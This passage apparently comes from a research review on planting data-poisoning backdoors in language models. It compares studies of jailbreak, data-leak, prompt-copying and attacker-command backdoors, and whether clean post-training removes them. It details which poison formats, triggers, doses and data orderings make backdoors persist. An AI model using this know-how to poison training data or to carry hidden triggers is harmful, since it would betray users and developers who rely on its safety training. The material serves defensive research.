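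A language model already encodes the length of its input, so length is a less abstract condition than it sounds. The model needs the position of each token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Wen and colleagues could easily read an input's length from the early layers of both clean and backdoored models. The information faded towards the output in the clean model but remained in the backdoored one. Fine-tuning only had to teach the model to use length information it already had.

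The action was also easy because the model only had to choose a label. In one set of experiments, a clean model already chose the target label for 25% of the test inputs.

More precise length triggers were more fragile. When Wen and colleagues added 100 correctly labeled examples that met the length condition, the attack's success rate fell to 78% if the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95% if it was any length above a threshold. They also tried a trigger that required both a rare string and a minimum length. With equal numbers of examples for each condition, the model only partly learned the length condition, and the string alone began to trigger the backdoor. Giving more weight to examples near the minimum length fixed this, which fits the idea that near misses account for much of the extra poisoned data a compound rule needs.

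The same kind of trigger also worked with harder actions. A model trained to reveal its hidden instructions did so every time once the input was a few tokens past the threshold. A model trained to copy the conversation into an email tool did so correctly in 75% of the longest conversations. These experiments used different data from the classification tests, so the lower success rate is only weak evidence that copying the conversation was harder to learn.

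### Why these counts can't be ranked

The counts of 90 examples for a length trigger, 250 documents for gibberish and 750 examples for a hidden tool call can't be read as a scale of difficulty, because the experiments differ in too many ways besides the trigger and the action.

| Study | Trigger and action | Training | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Input length; choose a class | All parameters, three passes | Average success rate | 91% with 90 examples |
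| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Text in the agent's context; leak data | All parameters | Share of tasks with a leak | 1% with 80; 97% with 100 |
| *SilentCall* | Date; add a fixed tool call | Small added set of parameters, two passes | At least 90% success in a run | None below 750; common from about 1,000 |
| Kaneko | *k* strings; give a fixed reply | All parameters | At most 5% average error | Median rises with *k* |

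The number of passes alone changes the comparison. Wen and colleagues trained their models on each of the 90 examples three times, for a total of 270 presentations. SilentCall trained its models on each of 750 examples twice, for a total of 1,500. SilentCall therefore used more than eight times as many examples, but about five and a half times as many presentations.

How poisoned examples are spread across batches also matters. SilentCall trained on 750 poisoned and 795 benign examples in batches of 32. A typical batch therefore contained about 16 poisoned examples, and the whole run took only about 97 steps. If the number of successive steps on poisoned data is what counts, as Souly and colleagues suggest, the tool-call backdoor may need fewer examples when they are spread as thinly as in pretraining.

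The learning rates are also hard to compare. SilentCall used a rate four times as high as Wen and colleagues did, but trained only a small set of added parameters, while Wen and colleagues updated the whole model.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how success is defined. The SilentCall run that reached 89% counts as a failure. Wen and colleagues' average of 91.4% had a spread of about 8.5 percentage points, so some of their runs would probably have failed the same test. Kaneko's measure includes misfires, which an attack success rate excludes.

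### Is a jailbreak complex?

The trigger for a jailbreak backdoor needn't be complex. Zhang and colleagues appended a string to the request. The model can learn to answer whenever the string is present, without checking whether the request is harmful, because it should answer harmless requests anyway. In Kaneko's terms, this is close to the one-string case. A complicated trigger rule is therefore a poor explanation for why the jailbreak failed while denial of service worked.

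The action is harder to classify. SilentCall's model could memorise one command and repeat it. A jailbroken model, however, has to write a different answer to every request, and no set of poisoned documents can contain all those answers.

A capable assistant can already write detailed answers, so it doesn't need to learn this from the poisoned data. It has also learned to refuse some questions, and the backdoor only has to change that decision. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) gives some direct evidence. Its poisoned fine-tuning examples contained a single word of agreement and no harmful content, yet the trigger could then lead the model to continue with a harmful answer. Almost all of that answer must have come from what the model already knew.

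Writing any coherent answer was a complex action for the weak models in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiment. A backdoor that is complex for a weak model can be simple for a stronger one. Similarly, input length is a simple trigger for a model that already tracks positions.

If this is right, a strong assistant should need fewer examples to learn a jailbreak than to learn an unfamiliar command, unless other training opposes the jailbreak, as safety training does in practice.

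## Why clean post-training removes some backdoors and leaves others

According to the *overlap account*, clean training removes a backdoor to the extent that it covers the same inputs and teaches the opposite behaviour. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so it opposes a jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model comply with those requests, more directly than it opposes the others. Very little post-training data involves gibberish or prompt copying. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety fine-tuning had overwritten their jailbreak backdoor, but they also thought their models might have been too weak to learn it. The overlap account could still apply to any jailbreak backdoor that does form during pretraining.

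### Shared requests are not enough

Shared requests alone don't explain why clean post-training removes some backdoors and leaves others. The jailbreak poison shared a source with the safety data, and the jailbreak attack failed. Context extraction survived, even though its poisoned conversations took their requests from OpenAssistant and Zhang and colleagues then post-trained the models on OpenAssistant conversations with normal replies.

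How much the clean replies have to correct probably matters more. Before safety training, a model often complies with harmful requests even without a trigger, so training on each refusal changes it a good deal. The same model rarely answers a question by repeating it, so training on a normal reply barely changes its tendency to copy.

A small calculation gives a feel for the difference. Let *b* be the log-odds of the target behaviour without the trigger, and let the trigger add *s*, so that the log-odds with the trigger are *b* + *s*. A clean example without the trigger trains the model not to show the behaviour. Its loss is ln(1 + *e*^*b*), and the slope of that loss is

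*e*^*b* / (1 + *e*^*b*),

which is the probability of the behaviour without the trigger. Clean training therefore pushes hard against behaviour that is common without the trigger and hardly at all against behaviour that is rare. The standard base model in *Safety Pretraining* completed 44% of unsafe prompts harmfully. If such a model copied its prompt 0.1% of the time, each clean example would push 440 times as hard against harmful compliance as against copying.

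Suppose both backdoors start with a 90% success rate, safety training cuts untriggered compliance to 1%, and ordinary training halves the rate of untriggered copying. Assume that *s* stays the same, because the trigger never appears in the clean data.

| Backdoor | Without trigger, before | With trigger, before | Without trigger, after | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
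| Prompt copying | 0.1% | 90% | 0.05% | 82% |

The jailbreak mostly disappears after safety training, even though the trigger shifts the log-odds of compliance as much as before. Before safety training, the trigger had to multiply the odds of compliance by about 11 to reach 90% compliance. Afterwards, it would have to multiply them by about 890. Pretraining does little to teach the model such a strong effect if harmful answers are common in the data even without the trigger.

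This is only a sketch. Clean training also changes parameters that the trigger relies on, so *s* can shrink too, and the sketch doesn't predict how fast.

### German as a stand-in for harm

Souly and colleagues came close to testing this with their language-switching backdoor. They treated answering in German as the "harmful" behaviour and imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers.

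GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, had learned the backdoor from either 90 or 180 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 of the alignment examples were enough to weaken the backdoor sharply, which is about as many as it took to plant it. With 100 or more, the success rate fell below 30% but didn't reach zero.

The researchers trained Pythia on 2,000 alignment examples in 250 small steps, which cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero whether or not they had first trained the model to follow instructions. In their earlier experiment, the same kind of backdoor weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 steps of training on ordinary pretraining text, or more than 1.7 million examples. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of training differed in format and settings as well as content, but the gap is very large.

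The result fits the log-odds sketch better than it fits an account based on shared inputs. The backdoor fired on English text containing the trigger, while the alignment questions were in German and had no trigger. The two had the German answer in common. A model would normally answer a German question in German, so training on the alignment examples required a large correction, which carried over to triggered English text.

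Souly and colleagues don't describe fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on the same number of English questions with English answers for comparison, so some of the drop could come from fine-tuning of any kind. They also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small set of added parameters, which might make a backdoor planted through it unusually easy to remove.

Clean data can also remove a jailbreak backdoor even if it contains no harmful requests. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model first on all the poisoned examples and matching refusals, then only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. This means overlap isn't necessary for removal, though it may make removal much faster. The difference in speed is uncertain because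 the 100,000 examples here and the 50 to 100 for GPT-3.5-turbo come from experiments with different models and objectives.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive clean post-training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from the Claude family to insert security flaws into code or repeat a hostile phrase when they saw a trigger. These backdoors survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. SFT was the most effective defence.

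This doesn't contradict the failed pretraining jailbreak, because the experiments were very different. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Such concentrated training can make a trigger's effect very strong, but an attacker who scatters documents across the web can't count on that. Also, neither behaviour they planted was a jailbreak. An assistant almost never replies with a hostile phrase when the trigger is absent, so safety training had little to correct.

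In later attempts to rebuild the hostile-phrase backdoor in open Llama models, standard safety fine-tuning mostly removed it from one model but left it in others, depending on the model and how it had learned the backdoor. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped most of the surviving backdoors from firing, although the pirate data contained neither the trigger nor the hostile phrase. The backdoor came back when the researchers then trained a model to talk normally again, so a backdoor that no longer fires may still be in the parameters.

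In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a trigger and acting on it. They studied agents built on Qwen3 8B that took a harmful action, such as deleting a file, when a trigger appeared. They assume a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender fine-tunes in a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains that one away, hoping to remove the first as well.

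Adding the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original attack survived intact only when the two triggers were of different types. When both were of the same type, such as two languages or two place names, the original attack either disappeared or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. This seems to result from overlap between the triggers, but the experimental design may exaggerate the effect. Huang and colleagues taught the agents to announce each type of trigger with its own stock phrase, so two backdoors of the same type shared a step that a real attacker's backdoor and a defender's training might not share.

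Training away the second backdoor then reduced the first one's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 cases, although this training never included the first trigger. Overlap between particular inputs does not easily explain such a broad effect. In one version of the procedure, the agents kept saying they had seen the second trigger but stopped acting on it. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a cleaned model whose output was normal. A low attack success rate after clean training is therefore weaker evidence of a clean model than it looks.

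### A backdoor that survived the whole pipeline

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors that survived post-training produced only text. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining that triggers an action, and followed it through a full agent pipeline.

Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters were each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a fixed command that gives the attacker control of the machine.

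The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. The other is an ordinary string, a kind of file path that already exists on the target's computers, so the user's own request can contain it. They also compared declarations, which state the rule, with demonstrations, which give examples of it.

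The table gives the success rates after all three post-training stages, averaged over three training runs. The first figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 samples contained the command. The figure in brackets is the success rate for a single sample.

| Trigger and documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, declarations | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
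| Rare string, declarations | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Ordinary string, demonstrations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

Clean models never issued the command. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

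The rare string seems to work fairly often on a small group of prompts and almost never on the rest. Its single-sample success rate is 1.8%. If every prompt had that same chance, at least one of 32 independent samples would succeed on about 44% of prompts, but the measured figure is 10.5%.

With declarations, success rose steadily with model size, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poison. But individual runs varied widely around the averages, ending anywhere between 24% and 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models might also have learned it better initially, and these measurements can't separate the two explanations.

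Some of the gap in the table between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from differences in the requests rather than the triggers. The prompts with the ordinary string were requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is a natural response. The prompts with the rare string were unrelated tasks, and the researchers deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The ordinary trigger did generalise well, since after SFT the 4-billion-parameter model was as likely to issue the command for file paths it had never seen as for paths in the poisoned documents.

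### What each stage of post-training did

In these runs, clean SFT exposed the backdoor instead of removing it. For the largest model trained on declarations, SFT raised the rare string's success rate from 0.4% to 13.1% and the ordinary string's from 30.2% to 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model can't yet follow the agent's chat format, so the backdoor has little chance to appear in its output.

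About half of the 135,000 general and terminal examples in the SFT data were command-line tasks with correct answers. The backdoor still worked, even though the clean data covered much the same kind of request. This is further evidence that shared requests alone don't explain which backdoors clean training removes. It is also consistent with the log-odds sketch, because a clean model would never write the attacker's command, so training on correct answers had almost nothing to correct.

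DPO and reinforcement learning changed little. The ordinary string's success rate was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, while the rare string's was 13.8% and then 10.5%. DPO was unlikely to do more because it ran for about 220 steps, against roughly 11,000 for SFT, with a peak learning rate one-fortieth of SFT's, and its answer pairs concerned safety, not commands. More relevant preference data may have a larger effect, since clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

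Clean SFT can also weaken a backdoor whose target is far out of place. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean SFT cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in coding agents from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Subsequent reinforcement learning barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

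Reinforcement learning may do so little because it scores replies the model itself writes. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model almost never writes the harmful action, so there is nothing to penalise. SFT trains the model on text written by people or other models, which can move its parameters further from where the attacker left them.

### Lower doses of the command backdoor

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the rare string. They had the resources for only one run at each lower rate. For the comparison at 0.1%, they used one of the three main runs. That run had ended at 20.0%, well above the average of 10.5%.

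| Poisoning rate | Documents | Any of 32 samples | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The rates of 0.8% and 1.4% are 8 and 14 of the 1,000 test prompts. This tiny effect seems real, because the agents never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. The slightly higher rate at the lowest dose is probably noise. These runs show that a trace of the backdoor can survive with 2,500 documents, but not that 2,500 documents are enough for a dependable attack.

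A run with a smaller model makes the pattern harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 50,000 documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens, and it reached 20.8% with the rare string. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8% with the same number of documents in 100 billion tokens. The smaller model also scored higher than all three runs of its own size at the full 0.1% rate, the best of which reached 9.4%. The amount of clean text may matter for this backdoor, or the result may have been luck. Until someone repeats these runs, they can't support a reliable dose-response curve or show whether a near-constant number of documents is enough.

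### Why stated rules might last longer than examples

Results differ much more between document forms than between seeds. With the ordinary string, the largest model reached 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues think that a demonstration teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches it something it treats as a fact. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use tools but never contradicts that supposed fact, so the agent can still use it when choosing a command.

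This is a reasonable guess, but the measurements don't confirm that the demonstrations ever planted a backdoor that post-training could overwrite. Before post-training, no group of demonstration models averaged above 0.3%. That low average doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the largest model trained on rare-string declarations averaged only 0.4% at that stage and still had a working backdoor later. Researchers could check by prompting the base model in a chat format that the demonstrations used and measuring how much the trigger raises the probability of the command. A large increase would mean that the model had learned the backdoor and then lost it.

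The declarations differed from the demonstrations in document form, but they also covered a wider range of writing styles, and that variety may help a rule carry over to new situations. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 90 percentage points, but no experiment has held variety fixed.

### What this means for the failed jailbreak

Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations in their jailbreak attempt. If declarations are much stronger than demonstrations for a command backdoor, the jailbreak may have failed partly because of the form of the poison, not only because of the attack's objective.

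The form of the poisoned data can't be the whole explanation, though, because the three attacks that persisted in the same study also relied on demonstrations. Demonstrations seem to be enough for some objectives but not others. A jailbreak might fail with demonstrations but work with declarations, or fail with both.

No published study appears to have tested a jailbreak backdoor with declaration documents in pretraining. The success of the command backdoor is only a weak guide to the likely result. Its target was one fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that involves more than reproducing a memorised string would last as well. Their post-training data also did nothing to train the model against producing the command, whereas refusal examples would directly train it against a jailbreak.

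Researchers could study the question without harmful content. They could plant the language-switching backdoor with each form of document, at several doses, and then train every model on the German questions with English answers that Souly and colleagues used. If backdoors planted by declarations survived this training and those planted by demonstrations did not, the failed jailbreak would be much weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general. If neither kind survived but a gibberish backdoor in the same models did, the overlap account would have much better support than it has now.

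## Jailbreak backdoors planted during fine-tuning and preference training

Zhang and colleagues could not plant a jailbreak backdoor with 100 million tokens of poisoned pretraining text, but a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor this way in GPT-3.5-turbo and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant from Meta that already refuses harmful requests. The amount of poisoned data needed to produce harmful compliance therefore depends heavily on the model and the training stage that the poison reaches, and the objective does not inherently require a large amount.

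### Little effect from 100 times as much data

Most of the fine-tuning examples were harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The poisoned examples paired a harmful question and the trigger with a harmful answer. For each poisoned example, the researchers added another that paired a harmful question without the trigger with a refusal. They used only questions that the model refused before fine-tuning, so any later compliance had to come from the new training. Each model trained on its data once, and a second language model judged whether the replies complied.

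Souly and colleagues varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They looked more closely at one Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. When a request contained a string similar to the trigger, the model behaved normally 93% of the time.

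Fine-tuning damaged the model's general abilities, but the poison doesn't seem to be the cause. On an easy set of science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75%, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples 50%. A developer who noticed the drop would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

All the obstacles that might explain the failure in pretraining are absent here. The assistant writes coherent answers. It normally refuses, so the trigger greatly improves its prediction of a harmful answer. It learns from the refusals that the trigger matters, and no safety training follows. The experiment therefore shows that a jailbreak backdoor can be planted with little poisoned data, but not which of these conditions makes that possible.

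### What the fitted equation adds

Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results with an equation. They found it by symbolic regression, a computer search through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data:

ASR = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β).

Here *n* is the dataset size and β is the poison count. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so the success rate climbs quickly towards a ceiling of 86%. The dataset size matters mainly at low counts:

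| Poisoned examples | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Solving for the count gives

β ≈ 6.6 × [ln ln *n* − ln ln(0.86/ASR)].

An 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in one of 100,000. The number rises so little because it depends on the double logarithm of the dataset size, which grows extremely slowly. If the equation held up to a million examples, the attack would need fewer than five more poisoned examples than it does at 1,000. The researchers found the same near-constant pattern for simpler backdoors in pretraining.

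The equation is only a rough summary. Its ceiling is 86%, but one model complied 96% of the time. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit about equally well over this range, and that slightly changing the data or the operations allowed in the search can produce a different one. They also preferred formulas that contained both the dataset size and the poison count, so the presence of *n* is weak evidence that clean data matter at all.

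Their other two equations need even more care. The one for language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo is

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β).

Taken literally, the equation predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed between 50 and 90. Rounding probably explains the gap, since a base of 0.94 also rounds to 0.9 and would predict 54 to 63 examples. The equation for the Pythia pretraining runs reaches 90% at β = 4, which makes sense only if β there counts poisoned batches rather than single examples.

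### What the matched refusals may contribute

Souly and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals in every run, so their curves can't show how much of the effect comes from each.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can strengthen a backdoor considerably. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

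With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, success peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger worked best, while unrelated clean instructions weakened the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, simplified here. Suppose the task contributes *u* to the new behaviour and the trigger contributes *v*. The poisoned examples always contain both, so training on them only requires that *u* + *v* = 1. The split depends on which change is easier to make. If training minimises *u*²/9 + *v*², the task contributes 90% of the new behaviour and the trigger 10%. Clean examples of the same task, with no trigger and no new behaviour, push *u* towards zero, so *v* must rise towards 1.

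In a jailbreak attack, the task is answering harmful questions, so matched refusals could prevent the redundancy problem that may have caused the pretraining attempt to fail. Clarke and colleagues show that contrast alone can make a failed backdoor work, with no extra poisoned data. Their result may not fully apply to jailbreak attacks, because most of their poisoned examples did not openly show the behaviour the model learned, whereas the jailbreak examples contained the harmful answers.

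### Language switching and compliance on the same model

Souly and colleagues come closest to comparing objectives in their tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, which covered both language switching and harmful compliance. Language switching passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. For harmful compliance, they report that GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. Llama needed 30 to 34 to reach 80%, according to the fitted equation, so GPT-3.5-turbo should need more than that. Its count could still be lower than the count for language switching, or well above it.

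Even exact counts would not settle the matter, because the two experiments shared a model and a trigger but differed in other ways:

| | Language switching | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned answers | The model's own answers in German | Harmful answers from a jailbroken model |
| Contrasting examples | All the other questions, answered in English | One refusal for each poisoned example |
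| Other data | None | Harmless instructions |
| Batch size | 1 | 32 in the Llama set-up that they reproduced |
| Scoring | Language of the reply | A second model's judgement |
| Earlier training against the behaviour | Very little | Safety training |

*The 'Sure' Trap* separates agreeing to a harmful request from carrying it out. Its poisoned examples contained only the agreement. About 50 of them made GPT-3.5-turbo agree almost every time, but it then stopped without giving any harmful content. With a similar number, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters also agreed almost every time, and they went on to give harmful content in 60% to 80% of cases. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed near 50 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, which independently supports the finding that this number depends little on dataset size.

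Teaching GPT-3.5-turbo to agree took about as many examples as teaching it to switch language. When the poisoned examples contained no harmful content, teaching models to agree led only some of them to produce it. Souly and colleagues used full harmful answers, and their attack had a high success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo.

*Pick Your Poison* compares three backdoors on one Llama 3 8B assistant by the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any real effect. That number was five for agreeing to harmful requests, nine for refusing harmless ones and nine for printing a fixed command. With randomly chosen examples, attacks of those sizes had average success rates of 34%, 20% and 29%, respectively. Agreeing to harmful requests was therefore no harder to plant than the other two behaviours, even though safety training opposes it.

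The counts are so low partly because the model trained on each example 100 times. The trigger for agreement also differed from the one for the other two objectives, and the test checked only for a fixed sentence of agreement, not whether a harmful answer followed. Still, these results show no sign that jailbreaks need much more poisoned data than other objectives. The hidden tool call in *SilentCall*, which safety training hardly addresses, needed at least 750 examples in a different set-up.

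### Learning rate and order

Training settings can change the number of poisoned examples an attack needs as much as the attack's objective appears to. Souly and colleagues tested a language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo with datasets of 1,000 examples, varying the learning rate by a factor of 16. The attack reached 80% success with 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate, but needed 90 at the lowest.

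The count rose by a factor of 4.5, while the learning rate fell by a factor of 16. If each example's effect were proportional to the learning rate, the count would have risen from 20 to 320. Between these two endpoints, it grew roughly with the square root of the reduction in learning rate. This is a single comparison on one objective, but it shows that a count can be misleading when reported without the learning rate.

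The order of the data also mattered. The attack on Llama worked best when the researchers scattered the poisoned examples and refusals at random through the dataset. When they put all of these at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples still worked well, but 20 did not.

The number of training steps may explain part of this. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill little more than one batch of 32, so they affect only one or two updates when placed at the end of training. If the same 20 poisoned examples were scattered through 10,000 examples, they would land in about 19 different batches. Souly and colleagues had already suspected from their pretraining experiments that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates.

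That can't be the full explanation, because 20 poisoned examples had some effect at the start of training, where they also filled only one or two batches. The harmless training that followed did not completely remove the backdoor, yet the same training beforehand prevented it from forming. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data changes the model in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end of a dataset of 1,000 examples than at the end of one of 10,000.

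Those runs used a constant learning rate. When the rate fell steadily towards zero, as it does in many real pipelines, poison at the end of training had almost no effect, while randomly scattered poison worked about as well as before.

### Preference data: corrupting the judge and then the model

Some of the earliest evidence on jailbreak backdoors comes from preference training, where the attack appeared to need much more poisoned data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator in reinforcement learning from human feedback who marks the more harmful of two answers as better when the trigger is present. They simulated this attack on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using the safety half of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs of answers.

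The poison first has to corrupt the reward model, which scores the assistant's answers. Without poison, the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, reduced this to about 43% when the trigger was present and left it unchanged otherwise. But the final assistant acquired a clear backdoor only when about 5% of the pairs (more than 2,100) were poisoned.

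One reason for the tenfold gap is that the reward model's choices were still close to chance at 0.5% poison. With the trigger present, it preferred the safe answer in 43% of pairs, which is only a slight preference for harmful answers. At 5% poison, it preferred the harmful answer in 72% of pairs, which gave the assistant a much clearer signal.

The assistant also has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. Suppose it does so on 1% of triggered prompts. One pass through the data would then yield about two harmful answers with 212 such prompts, and about 21 with 2,100. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed between 4% and 5% poison, but only 5% produced a clear backdoor in the assistant, so the number of harmful answers probably matters too.

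Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples. With 3% poison, the attack failed after one pass of reinforcement learning. It worked after two passes, but less well than with 5% poison and one pass, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total (about 2,550, counting repeats, against 2,130). This seems to contradict the finding that attacks on supervised fine-tuning need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, but the evidence is weak. Repeating a prompt may teach the model less than adding a new one, and they never varied the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed.

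Rando and Tramèr also tried SFT alone on data that was 5% or 10% poisoned. Even with thousands of poisoned examples, the trigger did not produce harmful answers to new requests, whereas Souly and colleagues succeeded with 100. Data quality may explain the difference. Souly and colleagues checked that their poisoned answers complied and their clean answers refused. Rando and Tramèr simply swapped the preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, where annotators often disagreed about which was better.

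### Ninety examples, then clean preference training

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* follows a jailbreak backdoor from SFT into preference training. The researchers started with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 refusals, and replaced 2% of the refusals, about 90, with harmful answers to requests containing a trigger. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on this data. After SFT, the models complied with more than 90% of requests with the trigger and almost none without it.

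Those 90 examples made up less than 0.4% of the SFT data, and the remaining refusals outnumbered them by 49 to 1. A jailbreak backdoor can therefore work even when refusals greatly outnumber the poisoned examples.

Either DPO or reinforcement learning on unpoisoned HH-RLHF data reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero at every model size. Adding more poison to the SFT data did not prevent this. In the smallest model, the backdoor had no effect after clean DPO even when the researchers had poisoned 4% of the refusals (180 examples).

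DPO on safety data barely affected Hu and colleagues' command backdoor. This fits the overlap account, because the preference data rewarded safer answers to harmful requests.

When only the preference data was poisoned, DPO produced a success rate of about 93% in the smallest model with 1.5% poison, and 100% with 2%. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, even 5% had almost no effect. DPO trains the model directly on the harmful answer, so the model doesn't first have to produce one itself. The failure at 5% seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's result, but they used different models and, in their main experiments, also poisoned the SFT data.

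When the researchers poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model, the attack succeeded in the larger models. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it, but this experiment can't establish that because it had no clean preference training between the two poisoned stages. In a more relevant test, they poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor largely failed to return, so clean DPO may have removed more of it than their conclusion suggests.

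### Larger models usually learn harmful behaviour faster

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned only one Llama model, so their results don't show how the number of poisoned examples needed changes with model size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 openly available models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples and poisoned up to 100 of them (2%).

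One type of poisoned data paired harmful questions with helpful answers, and was mixed with ordinary text from books. It had no trigger and no refusals for contrast, so it tested how easily a model loses its safety training in general. A second type taught political bias. Only the third was a backdoor, in which a date in the prompt made the model write insecure code.

Larger models learned more from the same amount of poisoned data. After five passes through the data, the increase in harmfulness score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.063 larger for each unit of log model size. If the logarithm is natural, the score of a model with 72 billion parameters would rise about 0.24 more than that of a model with 1.5 billion. The trend for political bias was smaller but also statistically significant. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but not statistically significant (*p* =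 0.13).

Gemma 2, a model family from Google, was an exception in that its larger versions were less affected by the two kinds of poison without a trigger. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor became significant too, but they decided to exclude it after seeing the results. The family may differ because its small model was unusually vulnerable, not because its large ones were especially robust.

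Other studies give mixed results on whether larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misclassify text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in the same paper, an attack meant to produce useless output affected the 11-billion-parameter model less than the smaller ones. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, though that is a narrow range.

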